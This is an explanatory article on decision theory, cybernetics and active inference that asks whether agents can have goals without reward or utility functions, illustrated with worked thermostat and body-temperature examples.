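# Can an agent act and pursue goals without a reward or utility function? Action and goal in predictive systems

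## What would it mean to have a goal but no reward or utility function?

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, having a goal usually means acting to maximize the expected value of a number, called a reward or a utility. Other traditions define goals without such a number. In cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that took shape in the 1940s, a goal is a value at which a feedback loop holds some quantity. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, a goal is a prediction that the agent makes true by acting. Researchers disagree about whether these are real alternatives or the first account in different notation, partly because the phrase "without a utility function" has several meanings.

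### Agent, policy, reward and utility

A human body, for example, has to stay near 37°C. At each moment it receives an observation x, such as a signal from nerves in the skin. The actual state, z, includes things the signal does not show, such as the temperature deep inside the body. The body then takes an action a, such as shivering, sweating or putting on a coat. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the next action based on the agent's history, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far.

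A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent's makers build or train it to make the sum of those numbers large. For the body, the reward might be 1 for every minute spent within half a degree of 37°C and 0 for every other minute. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that uses rewards this way. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's task as learning the rule of behaviour with the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually discounted.

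A utility function is more general. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, where an outcome may be an entire history, and the agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the agent stays warm with probability 0.9 if it goes out in a coat and 0.4 if it goes without one. If warm has utility 1 and cold has utility 0, the agent takes the coat, because its expected utility is 0.9 with the coat and 0.4 without. If carrying the coat lowers utility by 0.6, the expected utility with the coat falls to 0.3, and the agent leaves it at home.

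### The reward hypothesis and its limits

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward received over time. This is now called the reward hypothesis. If he is right, every goal corresponds to some reward, even if nobody has written that reward down.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the idea by asking which tasks a designer could convey to an agent through a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current step. They proved that some tasks have no such reward, including "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any of the four directions but must keep to it.

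A smaller case, adapted from one of theirs, shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and its task is to press a different colour in each room. Red-green and green-red are therefore acceptable policies, while red-red and green-green are not. The agent visits the rooms equally often whatever it presses, so a policy's total reward is one amount from the first room plus one from the second. The totals of the two acceptable policies are made up of the same four amounts as the totals of the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same sum. If both acceptable policies reach the maximum total, M, the unacceptable ones must also sum to 2M, and since neither can exceed M, both reach it too. No reward can therefore make both acceptable policies optimal without making the unacceptable ones optimal as well.

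Such tasks turned up in nearly every setting that Abel and colleagues tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether each set had a matching reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But the proofs assume that the reward does not depend on history. Relaxing that assumption solves the button task, because an agent that remembers its last button can receive a reward for pressing the other colour. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any given set of deterministic policies, some reward with several components captures it, although this gives up the single number on which the hypothesis rests.

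Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, came at the question from the other side and asked what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and they prove that a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if five axioms hold. Four are the classical conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for the existence of a utility function. The fifth concerns time. If the same experience t comes before each of two histories A and B, it may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and it may have no other effect on that preference:

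u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The button task breaks this axiom, because pressing red in the first room reverses which button is better in the second.

Aversion to risk can also produce a goal that no reward depending only on the present step can express. Suppose that a fair coin gives an agent 0 or 1, the agent then chooses to take a further 0 or 1, and its objective is the average total minus three times the variance. Always taking the 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, which scores 0.75. Taking the opposite of the coin's value always makes the total 1, which scores 1 because the variance is zero. Such a reward cannot single out this best policy, because the policy has to remember the coin. Bowling and colleagues point out that adding the missing memory to the state removes the obstacle.

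An instruction with a hard constraint, such as "go as fast as possible, provided that expected energy use stays under this limit", can conflict with the four classical axioms, and adding memory cannot resolve that conflict. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that a reward can encode only goals whose parts can all be compared and measured on one scale. So the reward hypothesis is true of a large and well-defined class of goals, but a goal outside that class can still be coherent. The button task also shows that reward and utility functions can differ in which goals they express, since a utility function over whole histories handles the task easily.

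### Three readings of "without a utility function"

Someone who describes a system as having a goal but no utility function may mean that the system stores none, that its makers used none to build or train it, or that none describes its behaviour.

Whether an agent stores a utility function is a question about its mechanism. A body shivers using nerves and muscles, and it need not contain a table that assigns values to temperatures. Whether the lack of such a table matters depends on what one takes utility to be. Wedgwood uses the word for a measure of an agent's preferences, and cites Lara Buchak's description of a rival view on which a utility function corresponds to a "real mental state". If utility is only a measure, an agent can have a utility function without storing one, just as a planet has a centre of mass without containing any marker of it. On the rival view, failing to find a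 utility function inside the agent would be evidence that it doesn't have one.

How a system was trained settles less about the finished system than one might expect. An agent that learned from rewards may end up with habits that happened to earn them and no representation of reward. Levine (2026) warns in *Math for AI Safety* that an agent trained to maximise a reward will often not adopt that reward as its own aim once it is in use, especially where conditions differ from those of training. By contrast, a base language model, a network that learns only to predict the next piece of a text, receives no reward. Its training does minimise a number, but that number measures the error in its predictions, not their effects on the world.

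The remaining possibility is that no utility function fits the agent's behaviour. This is nearly always false, but trivially so, because a utility function can be built to fit whatever the agent does. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* does this for any policy by assigning 1 to each action the policy would take and 0 to any other. A similar construction works for whole histories. Take any deterministic policy π, and assign utility 1 to every complete history in which each action is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 to all other histories. An agent that follows π always gets utility 1, because chance can change its observations but not whether its actions match π. No history has a utility above 1, so π is optimal, and any policy that departs from π with positive probability has a lower expected utility.

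A random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, so its expected utility is an average of theirs. It can therefore tie for the highest expected utility, but it can't be the only policy that achieves it. A utility function that is 0 everywhere produces such a tie. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites the corresponding classical result for rewards, that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with every possible behaviour.

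AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just lies twitching on the ground, which is maximising expected utility by this standard. So is a heater that runs at full power while the body overheats. In both cases the utility function assigns one to whatever the policy does and zero to everything else, so it adds no predictions to those we could make from the policy.

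The claim regains some content once we limit what the utility may depend on. Suppose it depends only on the current temperature and is summed over time. Suppose also that a body forever warms itself from 37°C to 38°C and cools itself back, although it could have stayed at either temperature. Its average utility is halfway between that of staying at 37°C and that of staying at 38°C, so one of those two policies does at least as well, and no utility function of the permitted kind makes the cycle the single best choice. *A simple toy coherence theorem* gives a more general result of this type for worlds without chance, in which the preferences revealed by an agent's choices must contain no cycles.

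It is hard to say how tight the limit should be. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), a blog post, discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are entire courses of events, this behaviour makes sense, since the traveller may like going round in circles. If outcomes are momentary states of the world, the traveller has paid $150 to end up in the same state. But that stricter rule also excludes sensible goals, such as writing a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years, because the state of the world in any one year need not show whether people read the book in earlier years. Strictly speaking, the traveller never returns to the same state either, being older and having new memories. The post's author has since lost confidence in its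 exact definitions of coherence, though not in the broad argument. Until someone decides which differences between outcomes count, evidence cannot support or undermine the claim that no utility function describes a system.

### Surprise and KL divergence

The main rival accounts of goals start from predictive systems, whose basic operation is to assign probabilities to what they will observe and correct those probabilities afterwards. Two quantities measure how well such a system is doing.

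The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave it beforehand. The term doesn't imply that the system feels anything. If a predictive system gives a warm reading a probability of 0.9 and a cold one 0.1, then a warm reading has a surprise of 0.11 and a cold one 2.30, using natural logarithms. An observation given a probability of 1 has no surprise, and surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

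The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average extra surprise that comes from expecting one distribution when another is the true one. If p gives the true probabilities and q the predicted ones, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible observations x. Suppose that warm and cold readings in fact occur equally often. The system above then has an average surprise of 1.20, half of 0.11 plus half of 2.30. A system with the correct probabilities would average 0.69, because a fair coin toss is surprising even to someone who knows that it is fair. The difference, 0.51, is the KL divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric: if 0.9 and 0.1 were the true probabilities and the system expected an even split, the divergence would be 0.37.

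Levine describes language model training in these terms. The model's average surprise at human text equals the KL divergence between the true distribution of that text and the model's distribution, plus a constant that the model cannot change, so training that lowers the surprise also lowers the divergence.

A system can reduce a mismatch between its predictions and the world in two ways. It can revise its probabilities, which is ordinary learning, or it can act to make its observations fit the probabilities it already has. Levine gives the example of a creature whose goal distribution, the probabilities that specify what it is to bring about, lies almost entirely on a body temperature of 37°C. The creature finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. This description includes no reward, but the goal distribution may still contain a utility function.

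### Four tests for a definition of goal and action

So many things can be described as having goals that it is hard to define a goal in a way that excludes anything. Abel, Barreto and colleagues use an earlier philosophical definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. These conditions and a difficulty specific to prediction give four tests for any proposed definition.

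A system must be able to fail at its goal. Under the utility function that copies the policy, the system cannot fail, because whatever it does counts as its goal. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C, which an observer can describe as having the goal of doing so. A useful definition fixes the goal independently of the behaviour, so that a body at 35°C counts as falling short of 37°C.

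An account of goals has to distinguish wanting from believing. The standard picture does this by representing beliefs as probabilities and wants as utilities. Levine shows why the distinction matters with a delivery drone. With a different goal, the drone might drop a bomb instead of a pizza, and with a false map, it might set the pizza down in traffic. These two faults need different repairs. A predictive account uses probabilities for both beliefs and goals. If a body at 35°C contains a distribution centred on 37°C, we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether it has a mistaken belief about its temperature or an accurate belief and an unmet goal.

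A system with a goal should still reach it when something disturbs its usual means. For example, a person who cannot shiver can still warm up by finding a coat or sitting in the sun. Levine's counterexample is a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room cools, the thermostat increases its output, which cools the room further. No system withstands every disturbance, so systems pass this test to different degrees, and a good definition specifies the range of disturbances it covers.

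Finally, a definition must distinguish what a system does from what happens to it. Shivering and sunshine may warm a body equally, but only shivering is something the body does. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, where the energy comes from the ball and its operator. They argue that whether something counts as the system's own action depends on choices the observer makes, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which variables to include in the causal model, and that the same is true of goals and adaptation. Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can belong to the person holding it or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is using it for. If Abel and colleagues are right, a definition can pass this test only relative to a boundary, which it must specify.

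## Does a control loop have a goal?

A thermostat keeps a room warm without calculating the value of anything, and the argument that this counts as a purpose dates from the beginning of cybernetics. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that some machines have purposes of their own. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a present state and a goal.

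Rosenblueth and his colleagues contrast a clock with a torpedo that homes in on its target. A clock runs in an orderly way and serves its owner's purpose, but its movement has no final condition to reach. The torpedo's movement does, because signals from the target correct its course whenever it strays. In this process, which they call negative feedback, the margin of error between the present state and the goal controls the behaviour. Because the error exists now, this removes an old objection to purposes, that a future event would have to cause a present one. However, they apply the definition inconsistently. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then class a snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because it is too fast for any signal from the prey to correct it.

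### The parts of a loop

A loop compares a sensed value with a reference value, and the difference, the error, drives an output that changes what the loop senses. Take a room at temperature T, in degrees Celsius, with 5°C outside and a thermostat set to 20°C. With time in hours,

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 5) + 0.4(20 − T)

The term −0.1(T − 5) is the heat that leaks out, and 0.4(20 − T) is the heater's output, which is proportional to the error. The room settles at 17°C, where the heater adds 1.2 degrees an hour and the leak removes 1.2. It cannot settle at 20°C, because the error would be zero and the heater would be off.

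Integral control closes the remaining gap. It adds a second output proportional to the accumulated error, which keeps growing while the room is below 20°C. The temperature can therefore settle only at 20°C, where this second output alone replaces the 1.5 degrees an hour that the room loses.

Feedback can also make a system unstable. If the accumulated term is strong and the heater responds late, the temperature overshoots its target and swings back, and the swings can grow. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely. They conjectured that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

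### What the loop controls

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, applied the idea to living things, whose most important loops keep internal quantities such as body temperature within survivable limits. William Powers then built a general psychology on it in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), arguing that organisms vary their behaviour to control what they perceive. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* defends the same view. It argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs, and that the usual search for the causes of behaviour in earlier events fails for such systems.

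Perception is the right word for what a thermostat controls, because the loop's only contact with the room is through its sensor. Suppose someone puts a lamp beside a thermostat with integral control set to 20°C, and the lamp warms the sensor by 3 degrees. The loop brings the sensor back to 20°C, which leaves the room at 17°C.

In Powers's theory, loops form a hierarchy in which the output of a higher loop sets the reference value of a lower one. A person raising a glass has a high-level reference for where the glass should be. The error in the glass's position sets references for the joint angles, and errors in those angles set references for muscle tension. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly remarked that in a voluntary act we select a purpose, not a particular movement. In active inference, a later theory, similar loops follow from minimising free energy.

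Powers also proposed a test for finding out what a system controls. The experimenter guesses at a variable, works out how far an unopposed disturbance would move it, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than expected, the system may be controlling it. The experimenter then looks for the action that opposes the disturbance and checks that control fails when the system can no longer sense the variable.

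If the temperature outside falls from 5°C to −5°C, an unheated room cools by 10 degrees. The room with the proportional heater cools by only 2, to 15°C, and with integral control it eventually returns to 20°C. The heater's output changes a great deal in the meantime, as is normal in control. *The Things We Do*, which uses a car's cruise control as its example, describes purposeful behaviour as varying one's actions to keep a consequence steady despite unpredictable disturbances. The lamp changes the room's temperature but not the temperature at the sensor, so the controlled variable is the sensor's temperature rather than the room's.

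The checks on sensing and action are essential, because many things resist disturbance without being controlled. A marble in a bowl rolls back when someone pushes it, and thick stone walls keep a room's temperature steady. Without these checks, an experimenter who left gravity or the walls out of the initial calculation would wrongly attribute a purpose to the marble or the room.

### Where the reference value comes from

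Somebody set the thermostat to 20°C, which suggests that the goal belongs to that person. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make this objection in *A Matter of Time*. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but the standards by which that behaviour succeeds or fails have different origins, and a thermostat's function comes from its user or designer. If a preferred state were enough for agency, they argue, we could no longer use the concept to distinguish standards that a system generates from those that an observer imposes.

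The hierarchy partly answers the objection, because the reference value for a loop that controls a person's arm comes from another loop in the same person. But the highest loops also need reference values. Powers thought these were inherited, so any further explanation has to come from evolution. Many philosophers also appeal to evolution, defining a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. On that account, a body has the goal of staying near 37°C because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so.

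Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the standard in the organism's present organisation. A living body has to keep rebuilding itself, and each part relies on the others to do so. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on its pumping, and the heart depends on the rest of the body. The same dependence determines how fast it should pump in given circumstances. A heart that pumps too slowly is therefore failing by a standard set by its own body, whatever its evolutionary history. A thermostat doesn't produce its own parts, and it will last just as long if the room is cold.

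This account has trouble explaining goals that are unrelated to survival. The torpedo destroys itself by reaching its target, and people go on hunger strike. Barandiaran and Rama partly answer this objection by arguing that behaviour has a self-maintaining organisation of its own. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that support it, and a web of habits that depend on one another sets conditions for its own continuation. A hunger strike could help maintain that web while harming the body. This does not explain the torpedo's behaviour, but defenders of the account would presumably say that the torpedo's goal is its maker's.

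They also list three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system must start an action in relation to a goal, adjust the action to compensate for disturbances, and end it in a way that depends on the goal, by registering success, persisting or giving up. A thermostat clearly adjusts its action. It is harder to say whether switching on and off counts as starting and ending an action, and a thermostat never gives up on a setting it cannot reach.

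So the source of the reference value determines whose goal it is, but does not seem to determine whether there is a goal at all, since the torpedo corrects its course the same way whoever built it.

### Foresight and rewiring

A simple loop responds only to errors that have already occurred. Rosenblueth and colleagues accepted that this is true of an amoeba, which follows the source it responds to, but they pointed out that feedback can also use a prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be.

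A heater can also use information about the future. With a second sensor outdoors, it can add 0.1 × (20 − outside temperature), exactly the heat that a room at 20°C loses. The room then settles at 20°C in any weather without integral control, but only while the figure of 0.1 is right. If somebody opens a window and doubles the leak, the room settles at 17.5°C when it is 5°C outside. Integral control would bring it back to 20°C without any figure for the leak.

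Neither controller survives a change in what its output does. Levine's case of the thermostat wired to a cooler amounts to reversing the sign of the control term:

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 5) − 0.4(20 − T)

At 17°C the leak and the cooler now each remove 1.2 degrees an hour. The room falls to 14.2°C after one hour and −10.9°C after five, and it keeps getting colder until the cooler reaches its limit. Levine concludes that an agent would need a world-model, an account of which mechanism does what, to keep succeeding across such rewirings.

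Ashby had found a way to recover from some rewirings without one. His homeostat, a machine of four interconnected units built in the late 1940s, changed its own connections at random whenever a variable went out of bounds, and stopped when the variables stayed within bounds. It could settle again after he reversed one of its connections. A crude version for the room would flip the sign of the heater's output whenever the temperature fell below 15°C. After the rewiring above, the room would cool to 15°C in about 45 minutes, the sign would flip, and the room would warm to 17°C again. But the same rule would reverse a correctly wired heater on any night colder than −5°C. This trial and error also begins only after the system has failed, while Levine's argument concerns agents that respond well as soon as they learn what has changed.

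### Does the loop minimise a hidden cost?

A defender of utility functions can reply that a control loop has a utility function even if it doesn't store one. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman, a founder of modern control theory, asked under what conditions a given controller is optimal for some cost function. This is the inverse problem of optimal control, and we can solve it by hand for the room.

Let u be the output of the proportional heater. Write x for T − 17, the distance from where the room settles, and v for u − 1.2, the departure from the output that keeps it there. Then dx/dt = −0.1x + v, and the heater follows the rule v = −0.4x. Suppose that the cost at each moment is qx² + v², where q measures how much a temperature error matters compared with a change in heating. The rule with the lowest total cost is v = −kx, with

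k = −0.1 + √(0.01 + q)

Setting q to 0.24 makes k equal to 0.4. The heater therefore minimises 0.24(T − 17)² + (u − 1.2)², although nobody gave it a function to minimise.

The ideal temperature under that cost is 17°C, but the thermostat is set to 20°C. The same heater also minimises 0.24(T − 20)² + u² + 12u, which has its ideal at 20°C and adds a penalty for heating. The second expression exceeds the first by 14.4 × dT/dt + 18. Over any period, the totals therefore differ by 18 per hour plus an amount that depends only on the starting and final temperatures, so the same rule has the lowest long-run cost under both. The heater's behaviour therefore cannot show whether its goal is 17°C, or 20°C with a penalty for heating.

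Not every controller minimises a cost of the form qx² + v². Rearranging the formula gives q = k² + 0.2k, which is negative when k lies between −0.2 and 0. A heater with k = −0.05 slightly increases its output when the room is too warm. The leak is strong enough to keep the room stable anyway, but the heater is optimal only if temperature errors count as a benefit. Kalman's general condition for a linear system with one input rules out such cases. It requires the feedback to be stable and to amplify disturbances at no frequency. This is not enough for systems with several inputs, and Fujii and Narazaki (1984) added a geometric condition that completes the test.

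The restrictions disappear if the cost may also contain products of x and v. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that, for linear systems in discrete time, any feedback that stabilises the system is optimal for some positive-definite quadratic cost, one that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. But this wider class includes costs built around (v + kx)², which is zero exactly when the heater follows its control rule. Using such a cost is close to giving utility 1 to whatever the policy does.

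Stability still matters. The same paper warns engineers that the calculation can return a proper cost for a feedback that destabilises the system, even though a different feedback is optimal for that cost. For the heater with the reversed sign, k is −0.4 and the formula gives q = 0.08. But the rule that minimises 0.08x² + v² has k = 0.2, and it would stabilise the room. A quadratic cost of this kind can therefore describe the working thermostat but not the rewired one, so the claim of a hidden cost has some content.

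### Selection and control

A system whose behavior fits a cost function does not necessarily use that function to choose its actions. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, draws this distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try any option in a space of possibilities, gets a score for each, and needs only its final choice to be good. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions. A control process follows a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot try many flights and keep the best one, and each turn it makes affects which turns it can make later.

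We can measure how well a selection process did by comparing the option it picked with a random one, using the process's own score. A controller produces only one outcome, so to judge how well it did, an observer has to decide what else could have happened and what counts as good. A thermostat at least represents its target temperature, but Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats with no apparent target represented in any one place.

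Some AI safety researchers reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally for options that score well on an explicit objective. That definition rightly excludes a bottle cap, but it also excludes a thermostat, and would exclude a missile that steers by fixed formulas while tracking its target with a simple model of the world. A chess program qualifies because it searches through moves, though it is also a controller when it plays, since each move counts and can't be taken back. Demski thinks that systems start to look like agents somewhere before the chess program. He has no formal definition of the distinction between selection and control, and suggests they may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. On that reading, we treat a thermostat as a controller when we look at it from outside, and as the result of a selection when we calculate its hidden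 cost.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a well-known theorem that is narrower than its title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The title seems to imply that the thermostat with integral control must contain a model of the room, even though it had no figure for the leak. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem more precisely. A regulator that is as simple as possible among those that minimise the entropy of the outcome must be a homomorphic image of the system it regulates. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and a homomorphic image is a simplified copy that preserves the system's structure.

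Suppose a house has a gas heater and an electric heater, and either one holds it at 20°C on a cold day. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them is perfect, since the outcome never varies, but its action is not a function of the weather. The simplest regulators use the same heater on every cold day, so their action is a function of the weather, and that is all it takes to be a "model" of the weather in the theorem's sense. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state of the system. Low entropy only means that the outcome is predictable, so a regulator that reliably kept the house freezing would do equally well.

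Control theory has a stronger related result, the internal model principle, and the integral controller is its simplest illustration. When the room rests at 20°C, the accumulated term holds steady at 1.5 if it is 5°C outside and at 2.5 if it is −5°C. The term tracks the outside temperature without an outdoor sensor because a constant inside the controller matches a constant in the environment. If the outside temperature rises and falls every day, integral control alone leaves a daily error, and removing it completely requires a controller that can generate its own daily cycle.

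Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out what the general version assumes:

- The environment runs by itself, and the controller acts on a "plant", here the room, whose state it can observe fully.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters the target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller's state evolves without depending on its input.
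- Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. Adding the fourth gives the traditional conclusion that the controller models the environment. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth hard to motivate. They also call the third a strong assumption, because it rules out controllers that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of the target.

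*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops these assumptions by defining a model differently. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of agent and environment, such as all those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. In the paper's deterministic setting, the agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset R that the combined system never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, the observer attributes to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states that occur with that internal state in R.

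The proof matches each condition on R to a condition on the attributed beliefs. A system that starts in R stays there exactly when the attributed beliefs change as a reasoner's should, never ruling out a state that the earlier belief, the action and the new observation leave possible. R lies within the good set exactly when every attributed belief implies that the goal is met. An observer can therefore interpret any good regulator as having a model of its environment.

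That model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it, that the door is somewhere in R and will still be there a moment later, never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one, by contrast, has beliefs that change with the evidence. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice because a theorem that covers doorstops cannot support it. We also can't use the theorem to determine whether the thermostat has a goal, since the observer supplies the good set at the start.

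### The loop on the four tests

We can say that a loop has failed at its goal if we know its reference value. At 17°C, the proportional heater is 3 degrees short of its 20°C reference. But its output, 0.4(20 − T), equals 1.2 + 0.4(17 − T), which also describes a heater with a constant background output of 1.2 and a reference of 17°C. By that description the heater has succeeded, and we have to look at the dial to rule it out. Integral control removes the ambiguity, because it returns the sensed temperature to 20°C in any steady weather.

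The loop also separates desire from belief, with the reference value as the desire and the sensed value as the belief. This separation exists in the mechanism but doesn't show in the behaviour. A sensor that reads 3 degrees too high and a dial set 3 degrees too low both leave the proportional heater's room at 14.6°C. An engineer could tell which part to repair by checking the sensor against a second thermometer, but not by watching the room's temperature alone.

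The loop resists only some disturbances. It corrects for weather and open windows, but it fails as soon as its output has the opposite effect, as when a cooler is connected in place of the heater. It therefore has a goal only relative to a fixed connection between output and sensor. We would expect much more of a person, who would notice the cold and switch the cooler off.

The room's equation separates what the system does from what happens to it by giving the heater and the leak separate terms, and sunshine through a window would enter as another disturbance. But we still choose where the loop ends. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour active when the object itself is the source of the energy in its output, and they class a soaring bird as passive because it only steers energy that remains outside it. By that standard, a thermostat that opens a gas valve is passive, but the system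 is active if we include the boiler and its fuel.

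## How can a prediction bring about an action?

A thermostat keeps its reference value separate from its sensor reading. Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, replaces the reference value with a prediction. If a system predicts a body temperature of 37°C and senses 35°C, it has a prediction error of 2 degrees. It can reduce this error by revising its beliefs or by acting. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022) divides the revision of beliefs into perception, which changes the estimate of the current state of the world, and learning, which improves the model that produces the predictions. Action reduces the error by bringing the body temperature closer to the predicted 37°C.

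### Variational free energy

In active inference, perception and action both lower a quantity called variational free energy. Suppose that a system has a generative model p(x, z), which gives the probability of each combination of observation x and hidden state z, and a belief q(z), which gives its current probabilities for the hidden states. After it observes x, its free energy is

F(q, x) = Σ q(z) log [q(z) / p(x, z)] = KL(q‖p(z|x)) − log p(x)

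where the sum runs over the hidden states. The second form has two parts. The KL divergence measures how far the belief is from the one that Bayes' rule would give, and −log p(x) is the surprise of the observation. Since a KL divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise.

Free energy is useful because surprise is hard to calculate. To find p(x), a system would have to add up p(x, z) over every hidden state z that could have produced x, and a realistic model has far too many of them. Levine points out that the first form avoids this sum because it uses only p(x, z) and an average over the system's own belief.

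Suppose that a body is warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1, and that a skin sensor signals "cold" with probability 0.8 if the body is cold and 0.2 if it is warm. When the sensor signals "cold", the free energy is 1.47 if the belief stays at 0.9 for warm. Perception updates this belief by Bayes' rule, which lowers the probability of warm to 0.69 and the free energy to 1.35. The free energy now equals the surprise of a "cold" signal, so no further change of belief can reduce it. Action can lower the surprise itself by warming the body. If the sensor then signals "warm", the surprise falls to 0.30.

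### The rule for action

Temperature varies continuously, so we replace the two states with bell curves. Let m be the temperature that the system believes the body has, x the sensor reading, w₁ the precision of the sensor and w₂ the precision of the prior prediction of 37°C. Leaving out constants,

F = ½w₁(x − m)² + ½w₂(m − 37)²

The first term penalises a belief that disagrees with the sensor, and the second penalises one that disagrees with the prior. To lower F, the belief moves at the rate

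dm/dt = w₁(x − m) + w₂(37 − m)

and settles at the average of the reading and the prior, weighted by their precisions. Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, describe the same weighting in models of the brain's visual areas, which combine what they expect with what the eyes report according to how reliable each source is.

Action can affect free energy only by changing the reading. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, therefore let action follow the gradient of free energy through its effect on the senses. In this example,

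da/dt = −(∂x/∂a) × w₁(x − m)

The factor ∂x/∂a is how much the reading changes when the action changes by one unit. If one unit of heating raises the reading by one degree, the push to act is w₁(m − x), which is positive whenever the believed temperature m is higher than the reading x.

The rule sets the rate at which the heating changes rather than its level, so corrections add up over time, as in integral control. The rule also depends on the sign of ∂x/∂a. With the wrong sign, the system makes itself colder, like the rewired thermostat. The system must represent, or have built into it, the direction in which its actions change its sensory input, but it doesn't need to represent how they affect hidden states.

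### Predicted positions and reflexes

Some reflexes turn a mismatch in sensory signals into movement. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, sensors in the thigh muscle register a stretch, and the spinal cord makes the muscle contract. According to active inference, the brain moves a limb by changing the baseline signal that such reflexes restore. To raise a forearm, it predicts the signals that the muscles and joints would send if the forearm were already up. The actual signals differ from the predicted ones, so the reflexes contract the muscles until the two match.

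Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, includes hormone release and other automatic responses in the same account. Shivering would then fulfil a prediction of warmth. Kenny presents the account as a way to explain action without adding goals, rewards or utility functions from outside.

Many theories of movement use an inverse model, which works backwards from a desired movement to the muscle commands that would produce it. This calculation is difficult, and *Embodied skillful performance* explains that active inference replaces it with predictions of what the movement will feel like. The reflexes then supply whatever force is needed, much as lower loops do in Powers's hierarchy. Unlike a reference value, the prediction belongs to the same model that estimates where the arm is now.

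### Acting on a false belief

Because of this double role, a system that believed the truth would not act. Suppose a body's temperature is 35°C and its sensor reads it correctly, with a precision of 1. If the prior prediction of 37°C has a precision of 3, the belief settles at 36.5°C and the push to act is 1.5. If the prior has a precision of 0.25, the belief settles at 35.4°C and the push is only 0.4. In both cases, the push equals the amount by which the belief exceeds the true temperature.

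The false belief may not last long. If heating takes effect at once and the belief adjusts even faster, the body with the strong prior warms halfway to 37°C in 0.9 units of time, and the one with the weak prior takes 3.5. Both beliefs become true when the body reaches 37°C. But a body in icy water may stay at 35°C even while shivering as hard as it can. The system with the strong prior would then keep believing that its temperature was 36.5°C, whereas a thermostat set to 37°C would register the full error of 2 degrees.

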